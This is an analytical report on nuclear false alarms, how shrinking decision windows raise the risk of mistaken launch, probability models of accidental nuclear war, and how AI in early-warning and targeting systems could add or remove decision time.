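Governments sometimes raise the readiness of their forces in a crisis, usually to protect them or to send a signal. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command went to the second-highest of five alert levels and kept dozens of armed bombers in the air. The National Security Archive notes that several false warnings occurred during the crisis and remained almost unknown for many years. In one, which Sagan later described, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported on 28 October that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon. It became clear that the report was wrong only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

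In October 1973 the United States raised its worldwide alert to the middle of five levels after Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops into the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Nixon did not attend the late-night meeting where officials agreed to raise the alert. The Soviet leaders were surprised but did not respond with a nuclear alert, and the crisis eased within days. The danger in such a crisis is that either side may misjudge why the other is preparing its forces, which radar cannot show.

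Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's deterrent forces into a "special regime of combat duty" on 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine. His defence minister said the next day that command posts had taken on extra staff, while American officials reported no change in the weapons themselves. Both statements could be true, because many Russian missiles are ready to fire within minutes on an ordinary day, so an order like this may cause no change that satellites can see. The US government kept its alert level unchanged and postponed a missile test.

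### India and Pakistan in 2022 and 2025

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that crashed in Pakistan. Better sensors could not have shown it to be a false alarm, because a real missile was in flight. India acknowledged the accident two days later, too late to help the Pakistani officers, who tracked the missile for less than seven minutes. Pakistan did not retaliate. An attack probably seemed unlikely because the two countries were at peace and only one missile had come, but no published Pakistani record shows how the officers reasoned.

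In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. On 10 May Pakistan's military reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied that any meeting was planned. A ceasefire followed the same day. There is no public evidence that either side fitted warheads to missiles, but that doesn't prove much, because both would have had reasons to hide it. If India had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan during those four days, as it did in 2022, it would have been much harder to explain as an accident.

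### What supplied the correction

| False alarm | What the system reported | Time until resolved | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | A possible missile threat | Not recorded | No predicted impact points |
| October 1962 | One missile from Cuba | Until after the predicted impact | No explosion |
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile | A few minutes | No second radar; impact time passing |
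| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | From 2 to 2,020 missiles | Doubted in 2–3 minutes, closed after 32 | Sensors showed nothing; displays disagreed |
| September 1983 | Five land-based missiles | Minutes; no official record | Too few missiles; no radar confirmation |
| January 1995 | One rocket | Minutes; no official record | Path led away from Russia |

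Officers recognized false alarms mainly by checking a second source of data, and how quickly they could do this depended on where the fault was. In November 1979 and June 1980 the fault was in the computers, while the sensors were working correctly, so officers could check the warning in a minute or two by looking at another display. If the sensor itself is wrong, as in September 1983, officers have to check it against a different sensor, which may not be able to detect a missile yet. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine, the second sensor might confirm the attack too late to be useful.

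Political context explains less about why officers doubted the alarms. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that low tension made officers sceptical in November 1979, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult by then. Relations were worse in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but officers still recognised the error within minutes. Petrov doubted his satellites in one of the most hostile years of the Cold War. Political context might matter more to a president, who knows less about the equipment and more about the crisis, but none of the well-documented American alarms reached the president.

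Spare time mattered most when there was no other way to check a warning. The radar crews of October 1962 and the duty officer of October 1979 could wait until the predicted impact time had passed because they were dealing with a single missile. With 2,000 missiles, the same wait would have meant riding out an attack if the warning was real.

Brown credited "human safeguards" with stopping every alarm. People did stop them, but nearly always by checking information that the fault had not affected. With one radar and no confirmation, Odom had no basis for a judgement.

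### What the record leaves out

The list of known false alarms is incomplete and unrepresentative. Almost all the detailed records are American and cover about three years. No comparable records are public for China, India or Pakistan, and only a few are for the Soviet Union and Russia. Hart and Goldwater found that even in the United States, nobody had kept records of false warnings from computer and communications faults before June 1980, though NORAD staff thought such warnings might happen two or three times a year. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts, but no published count covers them.

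Governments also have reasons to keep alarms quiet. In June 1980, Brown advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the system with as little publicity as possible. The same memo described a six-second alarm on 28 May that the public did not learn about for decades. Accounts of famous alarms can also become exaggerated, as happened with the false alarm caused by the moon. So the record probably omits some incidents and overstates the danger of others.

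That no alarm has led to war says little about how dangerous each one was. Suppose that every alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference had the same probability *p* of ending in a launch. The chance of getting through *n* of them safely is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each of the four conferences of 1979 and early 1980 carried a risk of one in a thousand, the chance that nothing would happen was 99.6 per cent. Even with an appalling risk of one in ten, it was 66 per cent. A longer run of harmless alarms would rule out the highest levels of risk, but only if the alarms were alike. Nearly all the documented ones happened in peacetime, so they provide very little evidence about a false alarm during a war between nuclear-armed states.

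## Theory and probability models: why shorter windows would raise the risk

Few of the known false alarms happened during a crisis, so the claim that less decision time means more risk is based on reasoning about how leaders and organisations behave under pressure, and on models that combine counts of past false alarms with assumptions. The reasoning gives good grounds to expect the risk to rise, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

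### Pressure to fire before losing weapons

In 1959, according to the National Security Archive, White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner noted that detecting a Soviet missile launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles "before they are destroyed". But a leader who could lose the missiles by waiting has a reason to act on evidence that he or she would otherwise want to check.

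A simple calculation shows when firing would look worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability, in the leader's mind, that the attack is real. Let *B* be what firing before impact would gain over waiting if it is real, and *C* the harm of firing if it is not. Firing looks better only if

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The leader needs to be more than 50 per cent sure if *B* and *C* are equal, and more than 99 per cent sure if *C* is 99 times as large as *B*. Since *C* includes starting a nuclear war, the threshold ought to be very high. Vulnerable weapons lower it by making *B* larger. A short window affects *p* rather than the threshold, because the leader has to decide using the first sensor's report before a second one can confirm or contradict it.

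War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that *B* is close to zero for the United States even without counting its submarines. It uses published data on missile accuracy and silo hardness to conclude that the silo missiles would survive an attack. The United States might even have more weapons per target after the attack than before it, presumably because the attacker would have emptied many of the silos that American planners target. If so, launching under attack adds a risk of accident without adding deterrence. This contradicts the official reason for high alert, and outsiders cannot determine which view is right without classified data. In either case, the pressure on a president would depend on whether he or she believed the silo missiles would survive.

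### Each side's fear of the other

A country that does not want to attack may still know that its rival fears an attack. That fear gives the rival a reason to strike first, which gives the first country a reason to strike even sooner. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on this problem at RAND, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether each round of fear could multiply the chance of war even between two rational players who understood their predicament.

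A much simpler model than his gives the idea. Suppose each side's probability of striking in a crisis is a small amount *a*, from its own motives, plus a fraction *b* of the probability that the other side strikes. If both sides are alike, then

$$p = a + bp, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

If *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is 0.5, the probability is 2 per cent. Raising *b* to 0.9 increases the probability to 10 per cent, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

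The value of *b* depends on how much a country would lose by waiting to be hit, so short flight times increase it. If a warning would come too late to save the weapons, as it probably would between India and Pakistan, a leader who wants to use them has to fire first, before any warning of an attack. Forces that can survive an attack reduce *b*. Air Force Magazine argued for such forces in its introduction to Schelling's article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, saying they should not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

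### Authority given in advance

A leader who might be dead or unreachable before the deadline can authorize officers in advance to fire. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, cites a definition of launch on warning by the political scientist Paul Bracken that includes giving officers emergency authority before any fighting starts, with instructions to use it if they see signs of an attack.

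Letting commanders fire on their own authority saves the minutes needed to find and brief the leader, so missiles might be launched in time even when the incoming flight is short. But it also increases the number of people who could fire by mistake. If ten commanders each had an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading an alarm and firing, the chance that at least one would fire would be nearly 10 per cent.

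Authority of this kind is much safer for bombers, which can turn back. According to Marsh, the head of Strategic Air Command could send them into the air to protect them once NORAD had warned of an attack. Little is public about which states have such arrangements for missiles today. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation may require such an arrangement, while Chinese base commanders still have to wait for a formal order.

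### Missiles whose payload nobody can see

Satellites and radars cannot show whether a dual-capable missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead. If a leader in a conventional war thought that one in five such missiles was nuclear, rechecking the sensors could not raise the leader's estimate of the probability of a nuclear attack above 20 per cent.

A longer window helps less when a leader can't tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear or conventional than it does with a false alarm, because only the explosion reveals the type of warhead. It still helps somewhat, since the leader could contact the other government or see whether more missiles followed. This confusion is most likely at regional ranges, where dual-capable missiles are common and flight times are shortest.

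### Accidents and the case for readiness

Scott Sagan thought the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse at another moment. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he based this concern on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that people have little chance to intervene. Shortening decision time tightens the coupling because it leaves people even less chance to intervene.

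War on the Rocks lists incidents that fit this pattern. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear on an airbase fence nearly caused nuclear-armed fighters to take off, a failure that engineers would have been unlikely to anticipate. A bomber crash in Greenland could have set off a nuclear explosion at an American base, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet surprise attack.

Sagan also doubted that adding safeguards always makes a system safer, because each one adds parts that can interact. In June 1980, for example, a faulty chip caused a false alarm by corrupting messages that NORAD sent only to test its lines.

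Defenders of high readiness answer that this covers only half of the problem. Schelling explains in *The strategy of conflict* that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, guarding harder against one usually makes the other more likely. A Hudson Institute paper describes the same tension between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of accidents, and connects it to the stalemate over policy. If forces that took longer to launch tempted an enemy to attack, a rule that halved the risk of a mistaken launch could still make nuclear war more likely overall.

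High alert has also coexisted with decades of peace between the nuclear powers. A commentator for Warrior Maven adds that the United States has still never held a missile attack conference, which would bring in the president. Such a record can rule out only the highest levels of risk. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, calculated the highest yearly risk that is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with *n* years without such a war:

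$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, the figure is 8 per cent a year. Extending the period to 2026 lowers it only to about 6 per cent. The record also cannot show whether high alert helped to keep the peace or simply did not end it.

The argument for readiness does not support short windows, though, because crews who can fire within minutes reduce *L* in the earlier equation and leave the leader more of the flight time to think. A government could value that readiness and still want enemy submarines kept far from its coast to lengthen the flight time.

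### Illustration: alarms that outlast the window

Suppose that alarms take *t* minutes to resolve on average, and that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few drag on. The share still unresolved after *w* minutes is

$$e^{-w/t}$$

With *t* at 2 minutes, 0.7 per cent of alarms are unresolved after 10 minutes. If the window shrinks to 5 minutes, the share rises to 8.2 per cent. If staff or software then resolve alarms twice as fast, so that *t* is 1 minute, the share returns to 0.7 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but halving the window can much more than double the number of alarms still unresolved at the deadline.

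The formula treats an alarm that has already lasted five minutes as no harder to resolve than a new one. In practice, alarms that last are probably the difficult ones. Suppose that 95 per cent of alarms take 2 minutes to resolve on average and the other 5 per cent take 20. After 10 minutes, 3.7 per cent are still unresolved, and most of those are hard cases. Halving the window to 5 minutes raises the unresolved share to 11.7 per cent. Resolving the easy alarms twice as fast lowers it only to 4.5 per cent, because the hard ones still take 20 minutes on average. Resolving alarms faster also doesn't help if it means dismissing real attacks.

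### Illustration: the same alarm in calm and in crisis

How much a leader should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Take a warning system that detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack. If the prior probability of an attack in that period is π, the probability after an alarm is

$$P = \frac{0.99\,\pi}{0.99\,\pi + 0.0001\,(1-\pi)}$$

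On a quiet day π might be one in a million, and the alarm then means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. In a severe crisis π might be one in a thousand, and the same alarm from the same equipment means about a 91 per cent chance.

A second sensor that is equally good and fully independent would raise the quiet-day figure from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, so a leader who has to decide before the radars report loses important evidence. The prior is also a guess. If leaders in a crisis believe it is one in a thousand when it is really one in a million, a warning from one sensor will make them about 91 per cent sure of an attack, and they will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. Reciprocal fear could lead them to overestimate the prior in this way.

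American procedure seems to have worked somewhat like this formula. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (information about the other side's intentions and preparations). Any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, the intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. Because NORAD was concerned about sabotage, it was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack.

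### The models of the 1980s

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless their country was prepared to launch on warning, and they cited evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's alarm data, they concluded that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis.

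Rough arithmetic suggests how the figure could be so high. According to Marsh, NORAD's conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, and averaged about 143 a year. At that average rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 12. If 6 per cent of conferences lasted past the deadline, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would do so during the crisis.

But 50 per cent is not the chance of war, even in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues point out that the 1986 model does not estimate how often crises happen, and it covers only the alarm, not whether a leader would fire. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for treating retaliation as automatic if an alarm lasted too long. She attributed the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile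 tests and new rules on when to hold them. Her explanation is a good reason not to treat the rise as evidence of growing danger, although a conference that is routine in peacetime could look more serious in a crisis.

Marsh's estimate depends heavily on whether a second type of sensor must confirm a warning. She separates two policies that official language often merges. She uses "launch on warning" for a policy that requires a report from only one type of sensor, and "launch under attack" for one that requires warnings from both satellites and radar.

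For the looser policy, she used NORAD's six threat assessment conferences over about six years, or one a year. The expected wait for an accidental war would then be at least one year, and that short only if the president fired every time. For the stricter policy, two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other. At one alarm a year, the probability is

$$\frac{27}{365 \times 24 \times 60} \approx 0.000051$$

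and the expected wait is at least 19,467 years.

That figure is not very reassuring, because Marsh assumed that the alarms were independent, and one cause can affect several sensors. A real rocket, like the one Norway launched in 1995, is visible to both satellites and radars. The alarm count is also uncertain. NORAD's table lists two threat assessment conferences for all of 1978, but Odom's memo from that year lists three by 21 June.

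The comparison is still useful because short flights make the stricter policy hard to follow. Marsh estimated that confirmation by a second type of sensor would come 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. If a submarine missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, the president would have 2.5 minutes left at best and none at worst. A president determined to fire before impact might therefore have to act on one type of sensor, without the check that raises the estimate from one year to 19,467 years.

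### The 2013 model

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the whole chain from false alarm to launch for the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together to cause a disaster. In their model, false alarms occur at random, some persist or look serious enough to reach a leader, and the leader then either launches or does not. The model uses the stricter sensor rule in calm periods. During a crisis it uses the looser one, and an alarm that staff cannot resolve in time can also count as a serious sign of attack.

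They did not know most of the inputs, so they gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms about a possible threat | 43–255 a year in each country | NORAD, 1977–1983 |
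| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1–6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Models from the 1980s |
| Decision time, intercontinental missile | US 8–25.5 minutes; Russia 2–23 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Decision time, submarine missile | US 0–5.5 minutes; Russia 0–1 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance that a leader fires on a serious false alarm, in calm | 0–100%, averaging 33% | One case, in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0–100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

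*Source: Barrett and colleagues; the averages in the last two rows follow from their distributions.*

The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance per year that either country would launch on a false alarm. The mean was 2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half of the risk came from calm periods, which last far longer than crises. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm periods lowered the median to 0.3 per cent. A terrorist nuclear explosion that looked like an attack added little to the risk.

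Decision time was among the inputs that mattered most. In the model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's territory that any missile would take as long to arrive as an intercontinental one. The exponential formula helps to explain why. If alarms take 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, then with the most likely American decision times in a crisis, only 0.3 per cent of alarms about an intercontinental missile would last past the deadline. For a submarine missile the share is about 40 per cent, and for Russia, which would have practically no time to decide, it is nearly all.

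The decision times assumed for intercontinental missiles may be too long. Blair's schedule gives an American president about seven minutes, when 13.5 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved. Using his figure would raise the estimated risk from those missiles and reduce the estimated benefit of moving submarines.

Other weaknesses affect the result in different directions. The alarm rates were 30 years old in 2013. Barrett and colleagues think their crisis rate may be too high, because it comes mainly from the Cold War, but they expect that real systems can fail in ways the model leaves out. They also assume that Russian warning systems behave like American ones. Podvig (2025) is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet and Russian incidents are known, but he relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, which cannot supply an alarm rate.

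Halving the number of false alarms, as better sensors might, would cut the modelled risk by less than half. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that an alarm reaches the leader partly from how many past alarms did not. If they assume fewer past alarms, they have less evidence that staff stop them, so the estimated chance for each one rises. This effect comes from the statistical method, not from how warning centres work.

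Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, had earlier put the risk of nuclear war between the two countries at around 1 per cent a year. Its closeness to the 2013 model's 0.9 per cent is only weak support for either estimate, because Hellman's figure covers all causes of war, while the model covers only false alarms and takes its crisis rate from him. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman acknowledges that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to apply to deterrence.

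### How leaders would behave

The last two inputs in the table are the weakest, because Barrett and colleagues had no data on how often leaders fire on false alarms. For a crisis, they assumed that every probability from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calm periods, they lowered the average to 33 per cent by counting the Norwegian rocket as one case in which a leader considered firing and did not, although it is unclear whether Yeltsin considered firing at all.

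Suppose that a crisis starts in 2 per cent of years, and that half of all crises produce a severe false alarm, as Wallace and colleagues concluded. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then 1 per cent multiplied by the chance that a leader fires in response to the alarm. If that chance is one in two, the risk is 0.5 per cent a year. If it is one in a thousand, the risk is 0.001 per cent. The alarm data give no basis for choosing between these figures.

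Several other routes to war are missing. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* describes inadvertent wars that begin when one country misreads a training exercise. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 scenarios, including escalation from a conventional war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, warns in a summary of the 2013 model that measures against false alarms might also affect the risk of intentional war, which the model does not cover.

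In the 2013 model, a leader is also equally willing to fire whether the window is two minutes or twenty. In reality, a rushed leader might fire for fear of losing the missiles, or might refuse to start a nuclear war on unchecked evidence. Greater caution could cancel the effect of a shorter window. But in the simple example, cutting the window from 10 minutes to 5 makes unresolved alarms twelve times as common, so leaders would have to be one-twelfth as likely to fire on each one.

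## Fielded systems: what AI does and which minutes it changes

Decision time was among the inputs that mattered most in the 2013 model, so software that added or removed even two or three minutes could change the risk. There is little public evidence that AI does either today. People outside government mostly have to assume what role it plays. Kristensen and Korda describe the usual assumption as a supporting role that includes routine monitoring of nuclear forces but not launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

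*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI survey, draws on official documents and technical, media and industry reports on three of the nine nuclear-armed states. Many of its entries describe what AI could do for a weapon. China's DF-26 missile, for example, is listed because pattern recognition would help it hit moving ships, not because it is known to carry such software. A contract shows only that a military wants the software, and a test shows that it can work under chosen conditions. Decision time changes only once crews rely on the software in their daily work.

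### The United States

American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles, while people interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi does not report whether the Space Force has put it into service.

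In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the software to display data within five seconds of receiving it, with a goal of two. Every result should come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the source of the data. DIU wants displays for human operators and direct links to other machines, which could run partly or fully automated procedures.

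Companies had until 24 September to reply, so this is a plan for prototypes, not a fielded system. The project description covers missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning. But satellites and radars would also detect a nuclear attack, and DIU notes that other parts of the Pentagon could buy a successful prototype without a new competition. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the request to conventional air defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

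General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of bridging a gap before AI could enter the design of nuclear systems, which suggests that those systems contained little AI at the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking command networks, in which AI would sort incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command into the linked network.

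Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but was still making progress on AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

The reported uses of AI closest to the weapons are mundane and do not change how long a president has to decide. Drones inspect the surfaces of B-52 bombers, and government laboratories use AI to model ageing warheads. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI being used on the Trident submarine missile, and notes that the Minuteman III's guidance does not learn or adapt.

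### China, India and the other states

Most of the Chinese evidence concerns research and purchasing. According to Saalman, a state missile manufacturer began work in 2015 on recognising targets by combining data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders, which could help warning staff judge where a manoeuvring weapon is heading. The Chinese military reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning" platform in 2020, but it is for detecting cyber threats, not missiles.

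China's satellites seem closer to real use. Press reports that Saalman cites describe one AI-equipped satellite that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision and another that tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in 2022.

Indian officials say little about AI in nuclear forces, and Saalman writes that India's envoys to the UN refused to discuss the subject with her. In February 2025, the director of an Indian missile laboratory said the laboratory used AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni missiles.

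Saalman did not study Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and Kristensen and Korda do not discuss AI in detail for any country. This gap in coverage is not evidence that those six states use less AI.

| Use of AI | State | Stage | Possible effect on decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding false missile tracks | United States | In development in 2024 | Adds minutes |
| Combining missile-warning data | United States | Request for prototypes, 2026 | Adds minutes |
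| Inspecting bombers | United States | Reported use | None |
| Combining data from several radars | China | Research since 2015 | Adds minutes |
| Predicting the course of gliders | China | Reported research | Adds minutes |
| Tracking ships from satellites | China | Reported use, 2022 | May put pressure on other states |
| Producing missiles | India | Reported use, 2025 | None |

*Sources: Saalman; Agahi; DIU.*

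### Russia's Perimeter

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, is an automated command system that the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s, long before today's AI. It was meant to ensure that Soviet forces could retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

Outsiders know about Perimeter mainly from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, and from researchers who interviewed them, including Blair. In these accounts, leaders switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the General Staff, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch rockets that fly over the country and radio the firing order to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a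 version with no crew but rejected it.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has not published how much choice the crew has or whether modernisation has changed the system's role. There is no good public evidence that Perimeter uses machine learning.

Perimeter may give a leader more time. A leader who doubts a warning can switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation is likely if the missiles turn out to be real. That would fit Podvig's view of Soviet planning. But a few officers cut off from their superiors might have to decide whether to fight a nuclear war. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command while the United States does not.

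### The most that software could add

AI cannot slow a missile that is already in flight, so the flight time, *F* in the earlier equation, stays the same. Once the engines burn out, a ballistic warhead follows a path set by its speed, gravity and air resistance. Better software can predict the time of impact more accurately, and it might help an interceptor destroy the warhead.

Software could shorten the assessment and the briefing. Suppose that both took no time at all, which is impossible because a person has to hear and understand the warning. With Blair's figures for a Russian attack, this would leave

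$$D = F - w_{\text{detect}} - L = 27 - 1 - 10 = 16$$

AI used only for assessment and briefing could add at most nine minutes to Blair's seven, and much less if the missile's flight is shorter.

| Attack | Flight time | Decision time on published figures | Upper limit with instant assessment and briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, Russia to the United States | 27 min | 7 min | 16 min |
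| Submarine missile, longer flight | 15 min | −5 min | 4 min |
| Submarine missile, shorter flight | 10 min | −10 min | −1 min |
| Fastest missile between Pakistan and India | 312 s | About −100 s | −75 s |

*Calculated from the figures of Blair and of Mian and colleagues. The first three rows use Blair's ten minutes for sending the order and launching the missiles.*

Between India and Pakistan, even a sensor that detected a missile launch instantly would leave only 12 seconds for a decision, because sending the order to retaliate and firing take about 300 seconds. AI could save more time only by taking over part of the launch process.

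### Faster sorting of sensor data adds minutes

Warning staff in Blair's schedule have about three minutes to assess an attack. If software cut that to one, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. The same software would have saved more time in the 1980 alarm that took eight minutes to resolve.

DIU's two-second goal covers only the time between receiving data and displaying it. Much of the three minutes is presumably spent by people comparing sources and agreeing how confident they are, so saving two minutes would require them to trust the software enough to shorten that discussion.

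The extra time would also come before radar data arrives. A president whose briefing ends two minutes sooner has longer to gather advisers and consider the options, but will have seen no more radar data by the deadline.

Better accuracy might therefore help more than speed. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or notice odd readings from a faulty sensor. The heat comparison might have helped Petrov in 1983, if the software could tell sunlight on clouds from rocket flames. It would have helped less in June 1980, when the sensors were working. It might have made matters worse during the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, because that rocket's early flight resembled a missile's.

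Software that discards false tracks will sometimes discard a real one. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of real missiles, an attack by 200 would still leave about 198 tracks, and nobody would miss it. A single missile would have a 1 per cent chance of being rejected. The errors may also have a common cause, such as a new type of missile that was not in the training data, and the software could then reject the whole attack.

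Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, told ChinaTalk that AI would be hugely beneficial for early warning and that banning it from nuclear command altogether would be a mistake, but he wants to keep it out of the decision to fire. Agahi is more cautious, because software that is good at detecting a launch may not account for the political and military situation needed to interpret it. They could both be right if AI only reported what the sensors had detected. An overall probability of attack would be harder to defend because it requires a guess about the enemy's intentions.

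### Faster conventional attack removes time

Military planners use "left of launch" for ways to stop a missile before it takes off, including sabotage, cyberattacks and air strikes. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article in The New Republic, traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. It argues that AI could make such attacks on nuclear forces more tempting by promising to show where the weapons are and when an enemy is about to use them.

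In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence together for planners, cut much of that work to minutes. AI did not produce this pace alone, since the strikes also needed enough aircraft and missiles.

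In a non-nuclear attack like that, a nuclear-armed state could lose radars, command posts and launchers within hours. Losing radars could delay a later nuclear warning by minutes, and a state with stored warheads might have to decide hours sooner whether to bring them out.

Predictions that an enemy is preparing to launch could shorten the time further. The New Republic reported that Rhombus, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy rate means little without details of what the system predicted, because software that forecast no launch every day would nearly always be right but would miss a real launch.

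The same technology can calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say it did so between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible that better intelligence would sometimes show a leader there is no need to hurry.

### Tracking hidden forces brings deadlines back

Mobile missiles and submarines give leaders time because an attacker cannot easily find them. AI might make them easier to find by searching large amounts of satellite, radar and sonar data. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, called continuous monitoring of other states' nuclear forces an especially destabilising use of AI.

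A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in China, summarised by Saalman, argued that AI could weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation without destroying it. It said that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in China and Russia, and that leaders would face more pressure to strike first. It added that better reconnaissance could also help by giving leaders more credible information when they distrust each other.

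Some American analysts worry that AI and better sensors will threaten submarines. Saalman cites a 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that predicts this and suggests adding road-mobile missiles. But the Tsinghua report predicts that AI will find road-mobile missiles. No public evidence shows that anyone can yet reliably track submarines on patrol, and the ChinaTalk discussion also treats transparent oceans, where submarines could no longer hide, as a future possibility.

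Finding a carrier from space is much easier than finding a submarine under water or a launcher in a tunnel. Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers among 100,000 similar-looking lorries. Software that recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers would flag 190 launchers and almost 1,000 lorries. The attacker would have to tell these apart before the vehicles moved. Even if that worked, the ten launchers the software missed would be left to retaliate. Repeated observation by different sensors would improve the odds, but an attacker who has to destroy nearly every launcher needs extremely good data.

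States with these forces may react long before an attacker gets that far, because they do not know how good the other side's software is. They might send launchers out earlier, mate warheads in peacetime or plan to fire on warning. A president who no longer trusted the submarines to survive would find the seven-minute deadline much harder to ignore. Better tracking does not change *D*, but it gives leaders who could have waited a reason to act within it.

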